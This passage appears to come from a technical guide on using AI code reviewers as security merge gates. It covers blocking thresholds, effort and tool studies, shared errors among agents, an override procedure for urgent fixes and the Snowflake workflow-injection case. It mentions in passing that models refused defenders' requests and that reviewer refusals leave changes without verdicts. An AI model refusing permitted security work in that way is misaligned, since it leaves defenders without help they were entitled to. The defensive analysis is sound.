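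So a team should keep the harms out of the prompt and apply the threshold in a script. This improved the decisions, but they were still no better than rejecting every patch. Kudum and colleagues also built a pipeline that asked a model for the risk without mentioning harms and combined the answer with a second model's score. It accepted 58% to 68% of patches when both kinds of error were equally harmful, and none when wrongly accepting a patch was ten times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one.

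A merge gate might not block everything at the same ratio. Half the patches in this test were bad, so a model needed strong evidence to bring a patch's risk below 9.1%, whereas the risk starts at 2% in the example with 1,000 changes. This test also measured functional failures rather than vulnerabilities.

Instead of asking the reviewer for a probability, a team can estimate one from how the reviewer labeled past changes. Using the replayed changes, the team divides the share of vulnerable changes whose most serious finding had a given label by the share of sound changes with the same label. Multiplying that ratio by the base odds gives the odds that a change with that label is vulnerable.

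At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a change is vulnerable are 1 to 49. Suppose "Critical" is the top label on 40% of vulnerable changes and 0.5% of sound ones. The ratio of those rates is 80, so the odds become 80 to 49, a probability of 62%. That is above the 33% threshold for blocking even a fix for a known vulnerability. Now suppose "Minor" is the top label on 20% of vulnerable changes and 10% of sound ones. The probability is then about 4%, which is enough to block an ordinary change to the search page but far too low to block a fix. Fixes have their own base rate and may attract more labels, so they need a separate calculation if the team has enough of them.

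### Paying for more effort

Some models have an effort setting that controls how much they think and check before answering. In principle, more effort could reduce both errors at once. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with three Claude 5.5 models at low, medium and high effort.

Each model reviewed the same 90 patches three times, once at each level. AI agents had written the patches to resolve issues in Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. The researchers labelled 55 patches wrong and 35 correct, mostly based on SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests. The reviewers could read the repository, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access.

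| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
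| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. Opus and Sonnet did so with at most one more wrongful rejection, so higher effort improved their accuracy, which a stricter threshold can't do. Almost all of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort, and most of Sonnet's came between medium and high. Haiku gained at both steps. Only the Opus part of the study had a publicly registered plan, and the Sonnet result could be due to chance under the study's main test.

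At low effort, Opus sometimes did almost no checking. It skipped its thinking step in 18 of 90 reviews and accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct, so skipping the step caused no errors there, but the other six were wrong.

Raising the reviewer's effort costs little. Moving Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each extra wrong patch caught, and moving from medium to high cost $2.30. Most patches in that sample were wrong. If only 2% of changes were bad and the gains stayed the same, each extra catch would cost about $13 and $70, respectively. Even $70 is little compared with the cost of most security incidents, so review time and the number of findings people must read are probably better reasons to limit effort than cost.

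Even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted many wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, roughly the rate they found for Django patches that passed the original tests. Accepting only the patches that Opus approved at medium effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 90.9%.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong but still accepted it. PRGuard similarly identified vulnerabilities without blocking them. In such cases, a team should look at its blocking rule before paying for more review effort.

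These results don't measure how well the models catch vulnerabilities. The defects were functional, and the prompt told reviewers to treat security remarks as feedback, not grounds for rejection. A model that noticed a SQL injection and followed those instructions would have mentioned it and still accepted the patch.

The labels are also open to dispute. Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, later checked the 55 patches labeled wrong and judged that 32 of them had failed a test for something the original issue did not require. A reviewer that accepted one of those 32 may have been right. Without them, 23 wrong patches remain, and the study no longer shows a reliable advantage for high effort over low in any model. The researchers also changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were in. The changes went in both directions and did not reverse any of the main conclusions.

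Opus may also have already known many of the official fixes. Given only the issue text, it could reproduce 67% of the lines in those fixes that did not appear in the issue. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues where it could recall the whole fix and 27% for issues where it could recall only part. Perhaps it compared patches with the fixes it remembered and overlooked small differences, or those issues may have been harder. It would not have memorized a company's private code, so its acceptance rates there could be quite different.

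Two of the study's three authors belong to Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses an AI reviewer as a gate. The results are unflattering to such gates, so a bias in favour of them is less likely. The study gives teams setting up a security reviewer good reason to test several effort levels on their own vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show which level to choose.

### How tools trade precision against recall

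The harness can shift the balance as much as the model can, as the two security harnesses in SecPRBench showed. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison, although it covers all kinds of review comments, not just security. The team built the reviewer, also called OpenCodeReview, at Alibaba and tested it against the review commands in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

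Five of the people who wrote the OpenCodeReview paper also helped create its test set, *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, with 1,505 reference comments. Of these, 391 came from human reviewers' comments. Language models running in Claude Code and in an internal review system generated the other 1,114, which experienced engineers checked. The references serve as the known issues, so an AI reviewer's comment counts as correct only if it matches one.

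| Model | Tool | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| | Claude Code | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| | Claude Code | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | OpenCodeReview | 1,096 | 25.2% | 18.3% |
| | Claude Code | 4,260 | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenCodeReview | 624 | 30.6% | 12.7% |
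| | Claude Code | 2,945 | 8.3% | 16.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | OpenCodeReview | 820 | 28.9% | 15.7% |
| | Claude Code | 3,742 | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| | Codex | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

With each of the five models that both tools used, Claude Code had higher recall and OpenCodeReview had higher precision. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code found 134 more of the reference problems than OpenCodeReview did, and it left about 30 comments on each pull request, compared with OpenCodeReview's four or five.

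Li and colleagues rank the tools by F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, and OpenCodeReview wins every comparison. Following the blocking rule, a team could instead weigh the extra comments against the severity of the problems found. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code made about 37 more unmatched comments than OpenCodeReview for each extra problem it found. Many teams would read that many comments to find a SQL injection, but nobody should do so to find an unclear variable name. With GPT-5.5, there is no reason to choose Codex on this basis, because OpenCodeReview beat it on both precision and recall.

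The true precision of all the tools is probably higher than these figures, because a correct comment counts as wrong if it matches none of the references. This may affect Claude Code more because it made many more comments, but an engineer would have to check a sample of the unmatched comments to know.

OpenCodeReview's precision may come partly from its final filter. After one agent explores the repository and writes comments, a separate step checks them against the diff alone and deletes any that the diff contradicts. This step keeps comments that depend on other files, because the diff can't disprove them, and it can't add new comments. Li and colleagues credit the filter with much of the improvement, but they don't report results without it.

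OpenAI also chose precision for the code reviewer described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). According to *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), ZenML's summary of the post, OpenAI wanted to limit false alarms so that developers would keep trusting the tool. Inside OpenAI, code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Precision makes sense for a reviewer that comments on everything, since developers who see mostly wrong comments may stop reading them. The balance between the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed flaws is different for a merge gate on login code.

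A model upgrade can also change how strict the reviewer is, even if no one changes a setting. When Claude Code moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, its precision doubled, but its recall fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. OpenCodeReview's recall also fell, from 20.0% to 11.7%. A team whose vendor switches models automatically could lose about half its recall while developers notice only that the comments have improved.

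### Combining reviewers

A team with two AI reviewers can block a change if either one objects or only if both do. Suppose both reviewers use the standard setting from the earlier example and err independently. The chance that both miss a vulnerability is then 25% × 25%, or about 6%, and the chance that both wrongly block the same ordinary change is 4% × 4%, or 0.16%.

| Per 1,000 changes | One reviewer | Block if either objects | Block only if both object |
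|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes passed | 5 | About 1 | About 9 |
| Fixes blocked | 3 | About 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| Ordinary changes blocked | 38 | About 74 | About 2 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 27% | 19% | 86% |

Blocking a change when either reviewer objects suits changes that should be blocked on weaker evidence, such as new code on the login page. Requiring both reviewers to object is better for fixes, where a wrongful block does more harm.

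Both rules lose their benefit when the reviewers make the same errors. Letting either reviewer block a change catches nothing extra if both always miss the same vulnerabilities, and requiring both to object clears no false alarms if both always raise the same ones. Two identical reviewers would produce the results in the "One reviewer" column under either rule.

Real reviewers' rejections partly overlap. In the effort study, Opus at medium rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high rejected 27. They rejected 22 of the same patches, so rejecting a patch when either reviewer objected caught 34, five more than Opus alone. Independent reviewers with the same rejection rates would together have caught about 42. The patch under review affected the verdict far more than the reviewer's model and effort level did. These two models come from the same company, but in SecPRBench models from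 different companies also missed many of the same flaws.

Kudum and colleagues got a similar result when they combined probabilities instead of verdicts. Their second model alone was more accurate than three of the four reviewers, and adding those reviewers' estimates did not help. It improved on GPT-5.5 so slightly that the gain could have been due to chance.

Majority voting among three or more reviewers has the same weakness. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which is about selecting research papers, explains the usual argument for majority voting, the Condorcet jury theorem. If each judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority becomes more accurate as judges are added. Three independent reviewers that each catch 75% of vulnerabilities would catch 84% by majority vote.

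By the same theorem, a majority vote does worse than a single reviewer on flaws that each reviewer catches less than half the time. If each of the three catches only 40% of some type of flaw, the majority catches 35%. Average recall on logic errors in SecPRBench was barely above half, so a majority vote would probably suppress correct warnings about the harder ones. A team that wants to catch those flaws should let a single well-supported objection count, even without a majority.

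*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives further evidence of shared errors, including a "popularity trap" that can arise when several models vote on candidate solutions. It also cites research on tests written to check code, in which models' errors clustered together while people's were widely spread. This suggests that adding a human reviewer to an AI reviewer would help more than adding a second AI reviewer, although the research did not test this on vulnerabilities. The paper treats overcorrection, the rejection of correct code, as a separate problem from shared misses, and both affect the choice between the two rules.

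### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes using AI agents to search for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. More than 80 agents took part, and they agreed there was a flaw in the code that handles encrypted messages. Ten agents assigned to review the claim, including one from a more capable tier of model, all confirmed it and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10.

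The supposed flaw was a padding oracle. Some encryption schemes add filler, called padding, to a message before encrypting it. If a program responds differently to a tampered message depending on whether the padding looks valid after decryption, an attacker can send many altered messages and gradually work out the original message. The agents believed that OpenSSL revealed whether the padding was valid.

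A separate agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases that should have produced different responses returned identical values, so the attacker would have had no difference to measure.

The agents had all wrongly assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key to the message. That is true of the original message, but when an attacker's altered message happens to have valid padding, OpenSSL gets a wrong key, and a later integrity check fails just as it does when the padding is invalid. More agents reading the same code with the same assumption added no information. If they had been reviewing a pull request, even a rule that required all ten reviewers to object would have blocked it.

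Agents can also agree to dismiss a real flaw. In lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices, Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed an overflow because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. He then asked another agent to search for different input dimensions. It found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the overflow, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

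These are individual cases from one person's search for bugs in existing code, and nobody has replicated them, so they can't show how often agents agree on something false. But Agarwal cites a study in which pairs of language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, so the OpenSSL case is unlikely to be a fluke. Using a model from another company may help. In a third project, libfuse, a second company's model found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that the first company's models had approved.

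A second reviewer is more useful if its job is to disprove the first one's finding by running a test. If it tries a reported SQL injection on the submitted search page and the injection works, that is a good reason to block the change, even if nine other reviewers saw nothing wrong.

A test that finds no problem is much weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) measured this with tests that a model had written to check patches. Each test first had to fail on the old code, to show that it could detect the problem. When such a test still failed on the patched code, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. When the test passed, accepting the patch was right only 30% of the time, because one test covers very little of a program's behaviour.

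The test can also be wrong. In Agarwal's search of wolfSSL, another encryption library, a proof of concept detected its own calculation, which seemed to confirm that the library was leaking secret information. Before relying on such a test to block an expensive fix, someone should run it on a version known to be safe and check that it finds nothing.

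## Handling an urgent security fix that the reviewer blocks

Someone reports an SQL injection vulnerability in an online shop's search page at two in the morning. By three, a developer has opened a pull request that fixes it with a parameterised query, but the AI reviewer has blocked the change. The team has to decide whether to merge the fix anyway, considering both whether the reviewer is right and what an attacker could do while they find out.

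### What a delay costs

If the chance that someone exploits a flaw on any given day is *h*, the chance that it happens during a delay of *t* days is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ. For illustration, if the daily chance is 2%, the chance of exploitation during a three-day delay is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The table gives the results for other delays and daily chances.

| Daily chance of exploitation | 4 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days |
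|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 2% | 5.9% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 10% | 27% | 77% |

A team that can clear a false block in four hours instead of three days removes most of the risk added by the delay. Because each wrongly blocked fix then does less harm, the team can use a stricter blocking threshold.

The formula assumes that the daily chance stays the same, but that chance rises sharply once attackers learn of the flaw. They may learn of it from the fix. In a public repository, anyone can read the blocked pull request, including the description of the attack and the test that carries it out. A stalled fix is therefore riskier there than in a private repository.

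CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in June that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes, but gave no figure. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the agency's new rules, says exploitation can come within hours of disclosure, but it gives no data either. A team can't calculate its own daily chance of exploitation from either statement, so it should try a high and a low value and see whether the decision changes.

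### Official deadlines for repairs and reports

CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Its directive of 10 June 2026, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines for US federal agencies based on whether a flaw is on that list, whether the affected system is reachable from outside, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives the attacker total or partial control. Tenable groups the combinations as follows.

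| Deadline | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Listed flaws that give total control |
| 3 days | Some other dangerous combinations, such as an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed system through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and several unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal system |
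| Next scheduled upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, will make its own matching rules mandatory for those services on the same day (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA encourages private companies to follow the directive but cannot compel them.

Perhaps only a few flaws need the fastest treatment. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Recent repair rates support his doubt. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cite Verizon's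 2026 breach report, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median full repair took 43 days.

Those figures measure how long organisations take to repair flaws in the systems they run, often by installing a vendor's patch. If an AI reviewer blocks the fix at the vendor, every customer has to wait longer before they can start installing it. A three-day delay there would equal the entire time an agency gets to fix the most dangerous flaws.

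The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities but not for fixing them. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the duties also cover products already on the market, and the Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

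Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that the reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that someone has exploited the flaw. A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited does not trigger the duty to report. The 72-hour notification must list any measures already taken and any steps users can take, so a manufacturer whose fix the reviewer has blocked must report without it. The deadline for the final report gives no reason to hurry the fix, because it is counted from when a measure becomes available.

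### How long people take over security changes

Human reviewers also delay and reject security changes. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 33,596 pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, checked the matches by hand and confirmed 1,293 as security-related. These include new login features and configuration changes as well as vulnerability fixes.

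| Pull requests that had been closed | Merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| By agents, not security-related | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| By agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| By agents, vulnerability fixes only | 53.9% | 3.35 hours |
| By people, not security-related | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |
| By people, security-related | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |

Siddiq and colleagues attribute these outcomes to human reviewers. That is probably right for most of them, since the data end about a year before Copilot could give an approval that counted. However, the figures do not separate out any decisions that bots influenced, so they are only a rough baseline for human review, and they do not show how often AI reviewers block fixes.

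They also don't show how often people block sound fixes. Projects closed almost half of the agents' vulnerability fixes without merging them, but some of those fixes may have been wrong or duplicates of other work. The average time to close a vulnerability fix was 84 hours, longer than the median, so some fixes must have waited many days.

Most of the gap between security changes and others comes from size, which the researchers measured by the length of the description. Among pull requests described in fewer than 36 words, projects merged 86.4% of the agents' security changes and 84.6% of their other changes. The middle group, with descriptions of up to 69 words, was similar. Among pull requests with longer descriptions, projects merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the others, and the security changes took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for the others.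 About three-quarters of the closed security changes were in this group.

Security words in a pull request's title hardly affected the outcome and, if anything, were linked to slightly fewer rejections. Human reviewers may therefore be less deterred by the language of attacks than the models that refused defenders' requests. Long titles were more often linked to rejection. For an urgent fix, a short pull request that does one thing probably has the best chance of quick human approval.

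### Comparing the fix with the code that is running

A reviewer normally checks whether a change is free of vulnerabilities. With an urgent fix, the team has to ask whether merging it will make the shop safer than it is now, because rejecting it leaves the old, vulnerable code on the servers for longer.

Suppose the fix has a one-in-twenty chance of containing a new flaw that is as easy to exploit as the old one, and that a proper review would find it. Waiting three days for that review exposes the shop to the 5.9% risk from the old flaw. Merging now and reviewing within three days exposes it to a twentieth of that risk, about 0.3%. Even if the new flaw were ten times as harmful, merging first would do less expected harm.

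The result depends on somebody doing the later review. If nobody does and the new flaw stays for six months, with the same 2% chance of exploitation each day, attackers will almost certainly exploit it. The risk from merging then rises to 4.9%, nearly as high as the risk from waiting three days. If the chance of a new flaw were one in ten, merging without a later review would be riskier than waiting.

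An incomplete fix can also be worth merging. Take the pull request that repairs the search page but leaves the same flaw in the price filter, and suppose each has a 1% daily chance of being attacked while it is vulnerable. If the team waits three days for a fix that covers both, the chance of an attack during that time is 5.9%. If it merges the partial fix now and the rest three days later, the chance is 3.0%.

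MalPR-Bench counts such a change as one the reviewer should block, which is fair as a test of code understanding. But the team can be right to merge even when the reviewer correctly reports that the price filter is still vulnerable. The team should record this as an override of a correct block, so that they don't later mistake it for a false alarm and loosen the reviewer's settings.

US rules already allow more time for a full fix when partial measures reduce the risk. Under the FedRAMP rules, a cloud provider does not have to fully repair a vulnerability on the urgent schedule if it first reduces it so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system over the internet. Under CISA's directive, taking a system off the internet can also lead to a later deadline. But according to Tenable, a listed flaw that gives attackers total control keeps its three-day deadline even on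 an internal system.

### When merging an incomplete fix is wrong

**Publishing a partial fix shows attackers what remains.** Once the search page's repair is public, anyone can read it and try the same attack on the price filter. If that raises the filter's daily chance of attack from 1% to 3%, the three-day risk is 8.7% after a partial merge, compared with 5.9% if the team waits. In this example, a partial merge is riskier than waiting once the filter's daily chance of attack exceeds about 2%. A team can avoid the problem by switching off the price filter until its repair is ready.

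**The attack still works with a small change.** A filter that removes one spelling of an SQL command barely slows an attacker who knows another. The failed SQLite repair in SecPRBench, which checked for too few bytes, probably had the same weakness, since an attacker can choose the size of the file. A partial fix should completely close a route of attack, such as one of two vulnerable pages.

**People will believe that a partial fix has removed the whole flaw.** If the merge automatically closes the ticket, or the company tells customers that the new version is safe, people may drop the precautions that were protecting them. The remaining flaw needs an open ticket with an owner and a date before the partial fix is merged.

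The fix could do more harm than the flaw. A repair to the login code, for example, might lock out every customer or let everyone in. The team should also hold a fix that irreversibly changes stored data, unless an attack is already under way.

The team may be able to take a safer measure that is just as quick, such as turning off the search page, revoking a stolen password or going back to an earlier version without the flaw.

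### A fix and a flaw in the same pull request

Expedited review for urgent fixes is also dangerous if it lets through everything else in the pull request. In a case at Snowflake, a data-storage company, a repair and a new vulnerability arrived together. The case began with a workflow in a public GitHub repository. Any GitHub user can post a report, called an issue, and the workflow copied each new issue into Jira, the program Snowflake uses to track its work.

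The original workflow stored the issue's title in a variable and passed it to another program as data. A pull request merged on 18 June 2026 changed the workflow to paste the title straight into a command that GitHub's machine would run. Someone who put a quotation mark and a command in an issue's title could make the machine run that command too. The new version tried to neutralise quotation marks, but only after GitHub had inserted the title. A condition that seemed to limit who could start the workflow was always true, so it restricted no one.

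Wiz (2026), a security company owned by Google, found the flaw on 23 June with an autonomous AI agent, under Snowflake's programme for outside researchers. The agent's first attack failed with a syntax error. The agent used the error message to correct the attack and obtained a Jira password token that gave read access to engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day by restoring the old, safe pattern, and replaced the token on 24 June. Snowflake says it found no evidence of unauthorised access.

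Wiz first blamed GitHub's Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that proposes repairs, for writing the flaw, but corrected its post within hours. The merged commit listed Autofix as a co-author, but GitHub had squashed the pull request, which combines all its commits into one and keeps the names of everyone who contributed. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) reports that the unsafe lines came from a separate commit of 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. In the corrected post, Wiz says that Autofix's documented contribution was a fix to a different file.

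Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether an AI checked the unsafe lines. Wiz says Copilot checked the pull request and found nothing wrong, while GitHub says Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to the code that caused the flaw. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's technology chief instead says GitHub Advanced Security, a scanner, examined those lines and missed the problem. Even if Copilot did report a clean result, its approval could not have counted towards the merge, because GitHub did not introduce that feature until September.

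Nobody has described this change as urgent, and the unsafe commit was almost ten months old when it merged, so the case isn't evidence that an expedited process for urgent fixes failed. But if Snowflake had let any pull request containing a real security fix bypass review, the injection in one file could have gone through with Autofix's repair to another. An override should therefore cover only the lines needed for the repair, and the developer should move any other changes to a separate pull request.

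The case also shows that someone may find a new flaw before the team does a full review. An automated agent found this one five days after it went live. This was a single flaw in a public repository, found by a company that was looking for one, so it is weak evidence of the usual time. Still, it suggests that the full review should follow within a day or so.

### An override procedure

Cloudflare's system registers an override before the AI review starts, so an urgent change does not have to wait for a verdict. CodeRabbit's command for approving a change without a completed review can serve the same purpose if the team stops authors from using it on their own changes.

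CISA's directive is a useful model for rules on overriding a reviewer, although it is not about AI reviewers. It requires agencies to write down who is responsible for repairing vulnerabilities and how they will validate, enforce and track the work, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. The procedure below applies those requirements to a blocked fix.

1. Confirm that the change is an urgent fix. A security engineer should have reproduced the flaw on the running version and opened a ticket. Meanwhile, reduce the danger in any other way available, such as by switching off the search page.
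2. Call the person who may decide. The team names a security engineer and a deputy for every shift in advance. Neither the author of the fix nor an AI agent can take this role. For code that handles logins or payments, the person responsible for that service should agree too. Having permission to merge without approval does not make someone qualified to judge the fix.
3. Read the reviewer's objection and test it. If the reviewer reports that the old flaw is still there, run the attack on the fixed version, with a few variations. If it reports a new flaw, try to trigger that one. If it objects to older code that the fix does not touch, open a ticket for that code and carry on.
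4. Require evidence that the fix helps. The attack should succeed on the version now running and fail on the fixed one. Where nobody can run the attack safely, the engineer writes down which lines stop it and why. For an incomplete fix, she also lists what remains open and checks it against the conditions in the previous section on incomplete fixes.
5. Keep all the other checks. The override lifts the AI reviewer's block and nothing else. The build, the ordinary tests and the security scanners still run. If the full set of tests takes hours, run a shorter set that the team has agreed in advance, merge, and run the rest immediately afterwards.
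6. Record the decision before merging. The record should contain the exact commit, the reviewer's verdict and findings, the evidence, the names of those who decided, any remaining flaw with its owner and deadline, and the time by which the full review must finish. It should also give the reason, which may be that the block was wrong, that the fix is incomplete but makes the software safer, or that no verdict arrived. The override expires if anyone adds a commit.
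7. Save evidence of any attack, then deploy. CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases, as Inside Privacy summarises it, has teams collect the required evidence before they apply critical patches, both within 2 to 24 hours of the flaw's listing. Some of that evidence exists only in a computer's memory and disappears when the machine is switched off. After deployment, repeat the attack on the live version to check that it fails.
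8. Review the whole change by the end of the next working day. Someone who took no part in the override should read it, and the AI reviewer should examine all of it again. The same person should search the logs for signs that anyone used the flaw before the fix went live. If the review is late, alert a manager, but don't automatically undo the merge, because that would bring the old flaw back.
9. Decide whether the block was right. Add a false block to the set of fixes on which the team tests its reviewer. If the block was right about an incomplete fix, add the case to the recall test.

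The team should rehearse this on a harmless change to check, before an urgent fix depends on it, that the deputy has permission to lift the block.

### When the reviewer gives no verdict

When an outage, refusal or timeout prevents the reviewer from returning a verdict on a change, the team has no objection to test. The gate can either let the change through or hold it. Suppose this happens to 2% of the thousand changes in the previous section's example. On average, that affects 0.4 vulnerable changes, 0.6 fixes and 19 others. The table uses the same illustrative harms as before: 100 for a missed vulnerability, 50 for a delayed fix and 1 for a delayed ordinary change.

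| Rule for changes without a verdict | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Let all of them through | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Hold all of them | 0.6 × 50 + 19 × 1 = 49 |
| Hold all except confirmed fixes, which a person decides at once | 19 × 1 = 19 |

The first two results are so close that a small change in the assumed harms would reverse their order. The third rule is clearly better than the first two because it holds the changes that can wait and sends the rest to a person. The calculation assumes that somebody finds the flaws in the held changes and that the person judges the fixes correctly and without delay. Mistakes would reduce the advantage, but only frequent mistakes would remove it.

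A reviewer's failures to return a verdict may not be random. If changes above a certain size pass unread, an author who wants to avoid review can add files until the pull request exceeds that size. If a reviewer tends to refuse to review changes that describe attacks, security fixes will be overrepresented among the changes left without a verdict. A gate should therefore record a missing verdict as a separate result with its cause, and never as a pass.

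If the reviewer fails to complete its review of an ordinary change, the gate can retry once, try a second reviewer that the team has also tested, and then hold the change for a person. An urgent fix should go to the on-call engineer as soon as the first attempt fails, while the retry runs. The engineer then follows the override procedure, but has to read the change more carefully because no reviewer has examined it. A time limit on each review lets the gate treat a missing response as a failure.

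Large changes need a different remedy, because a retry will probably fail in the same way. Letting them through unread is hard to justify because recall in SecPRBench was lowest on flaws that spread over many files. Holding them may delay security work more than other work. Among the ag

 pull requests that Siddiq and colleagues studied, the security-related ones touched an average of 30 files and added or removed an average of 5,301 lines, compared with 15 files and 1,556 lines for the others. A few huge changes may account for much of that difference.

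Reviewing a large change in pieces is better than not reviewing it at all, but a reviewer that sees one piece at a time can miss a flaw that depends on two pieces together. If the change is an urgent fix, the engineer should ask the developer for the smallest version that stops the attack and leave cleanup for later. For the search page, that version replaces one query, and for Snowflake, it restored a few lines that had been safe before.

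## Deciding what people must still oversee

The override procedure sends an urgent fix to a person who can judge it. Most changes are not urgent, and many of them can merge without a second person reading them if an AI reviewer's approval counts towards the approvals required. To decide which changes still need a human reader, a team needs to know how much human review adds after an AI review, and how soon the team would notice if the AI began to miss more problems.

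### The case for ending compulsory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. The paper relies on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

Teams want code review to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can do all of this at lower cost. The main evidence on defects is that agents went from resolving about 1.7% of the issues in SWE-bench to more than 70% in roughly two years. But an agent resolving an issue is given a report of what is wrong, while a security reviewer has to notice a flaw that nobody has reported. Even the best model tested in SecPRBench missed many such flaws.

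The claim about knowledge is weaker. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations on demand, and accepts that teams may lose some informal conversation. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked questions and passed on knowledge. This matters for security because an engineer who has to judge an urgent fix needs to know the code already.

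Monperrus also argues that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so the reviewer approves it without the slow analysis needed to find subtle errors. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people read each change less carefully.

Monperrus's last premise is that the flaws only a person would catch are now too few to justify the time human review takes, but Monperrus gives no count of them. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and code authors often wait more than a day for a response.

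SecPRBench seems to support this premise, but its test set excludes flaws that human reviewers stopped before the merge, because those never became public vulnerabilities. The projects had merged all 265 vulnerable changes in the set, so whatever review those changes received had missed the flaws, and the best AI reviewers found most of them. People may be catching many other flaws that AI reviewers would miss. A fair comparison would give people and AI reviewers the same changes, including some that people had stopped.

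Even Monperrus keeps human oversight for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. The disagreement is therefore about routine changes, which are hard to identify in advance. For example, the change that introduced a use-after-free bug into curl altered only nine lines.

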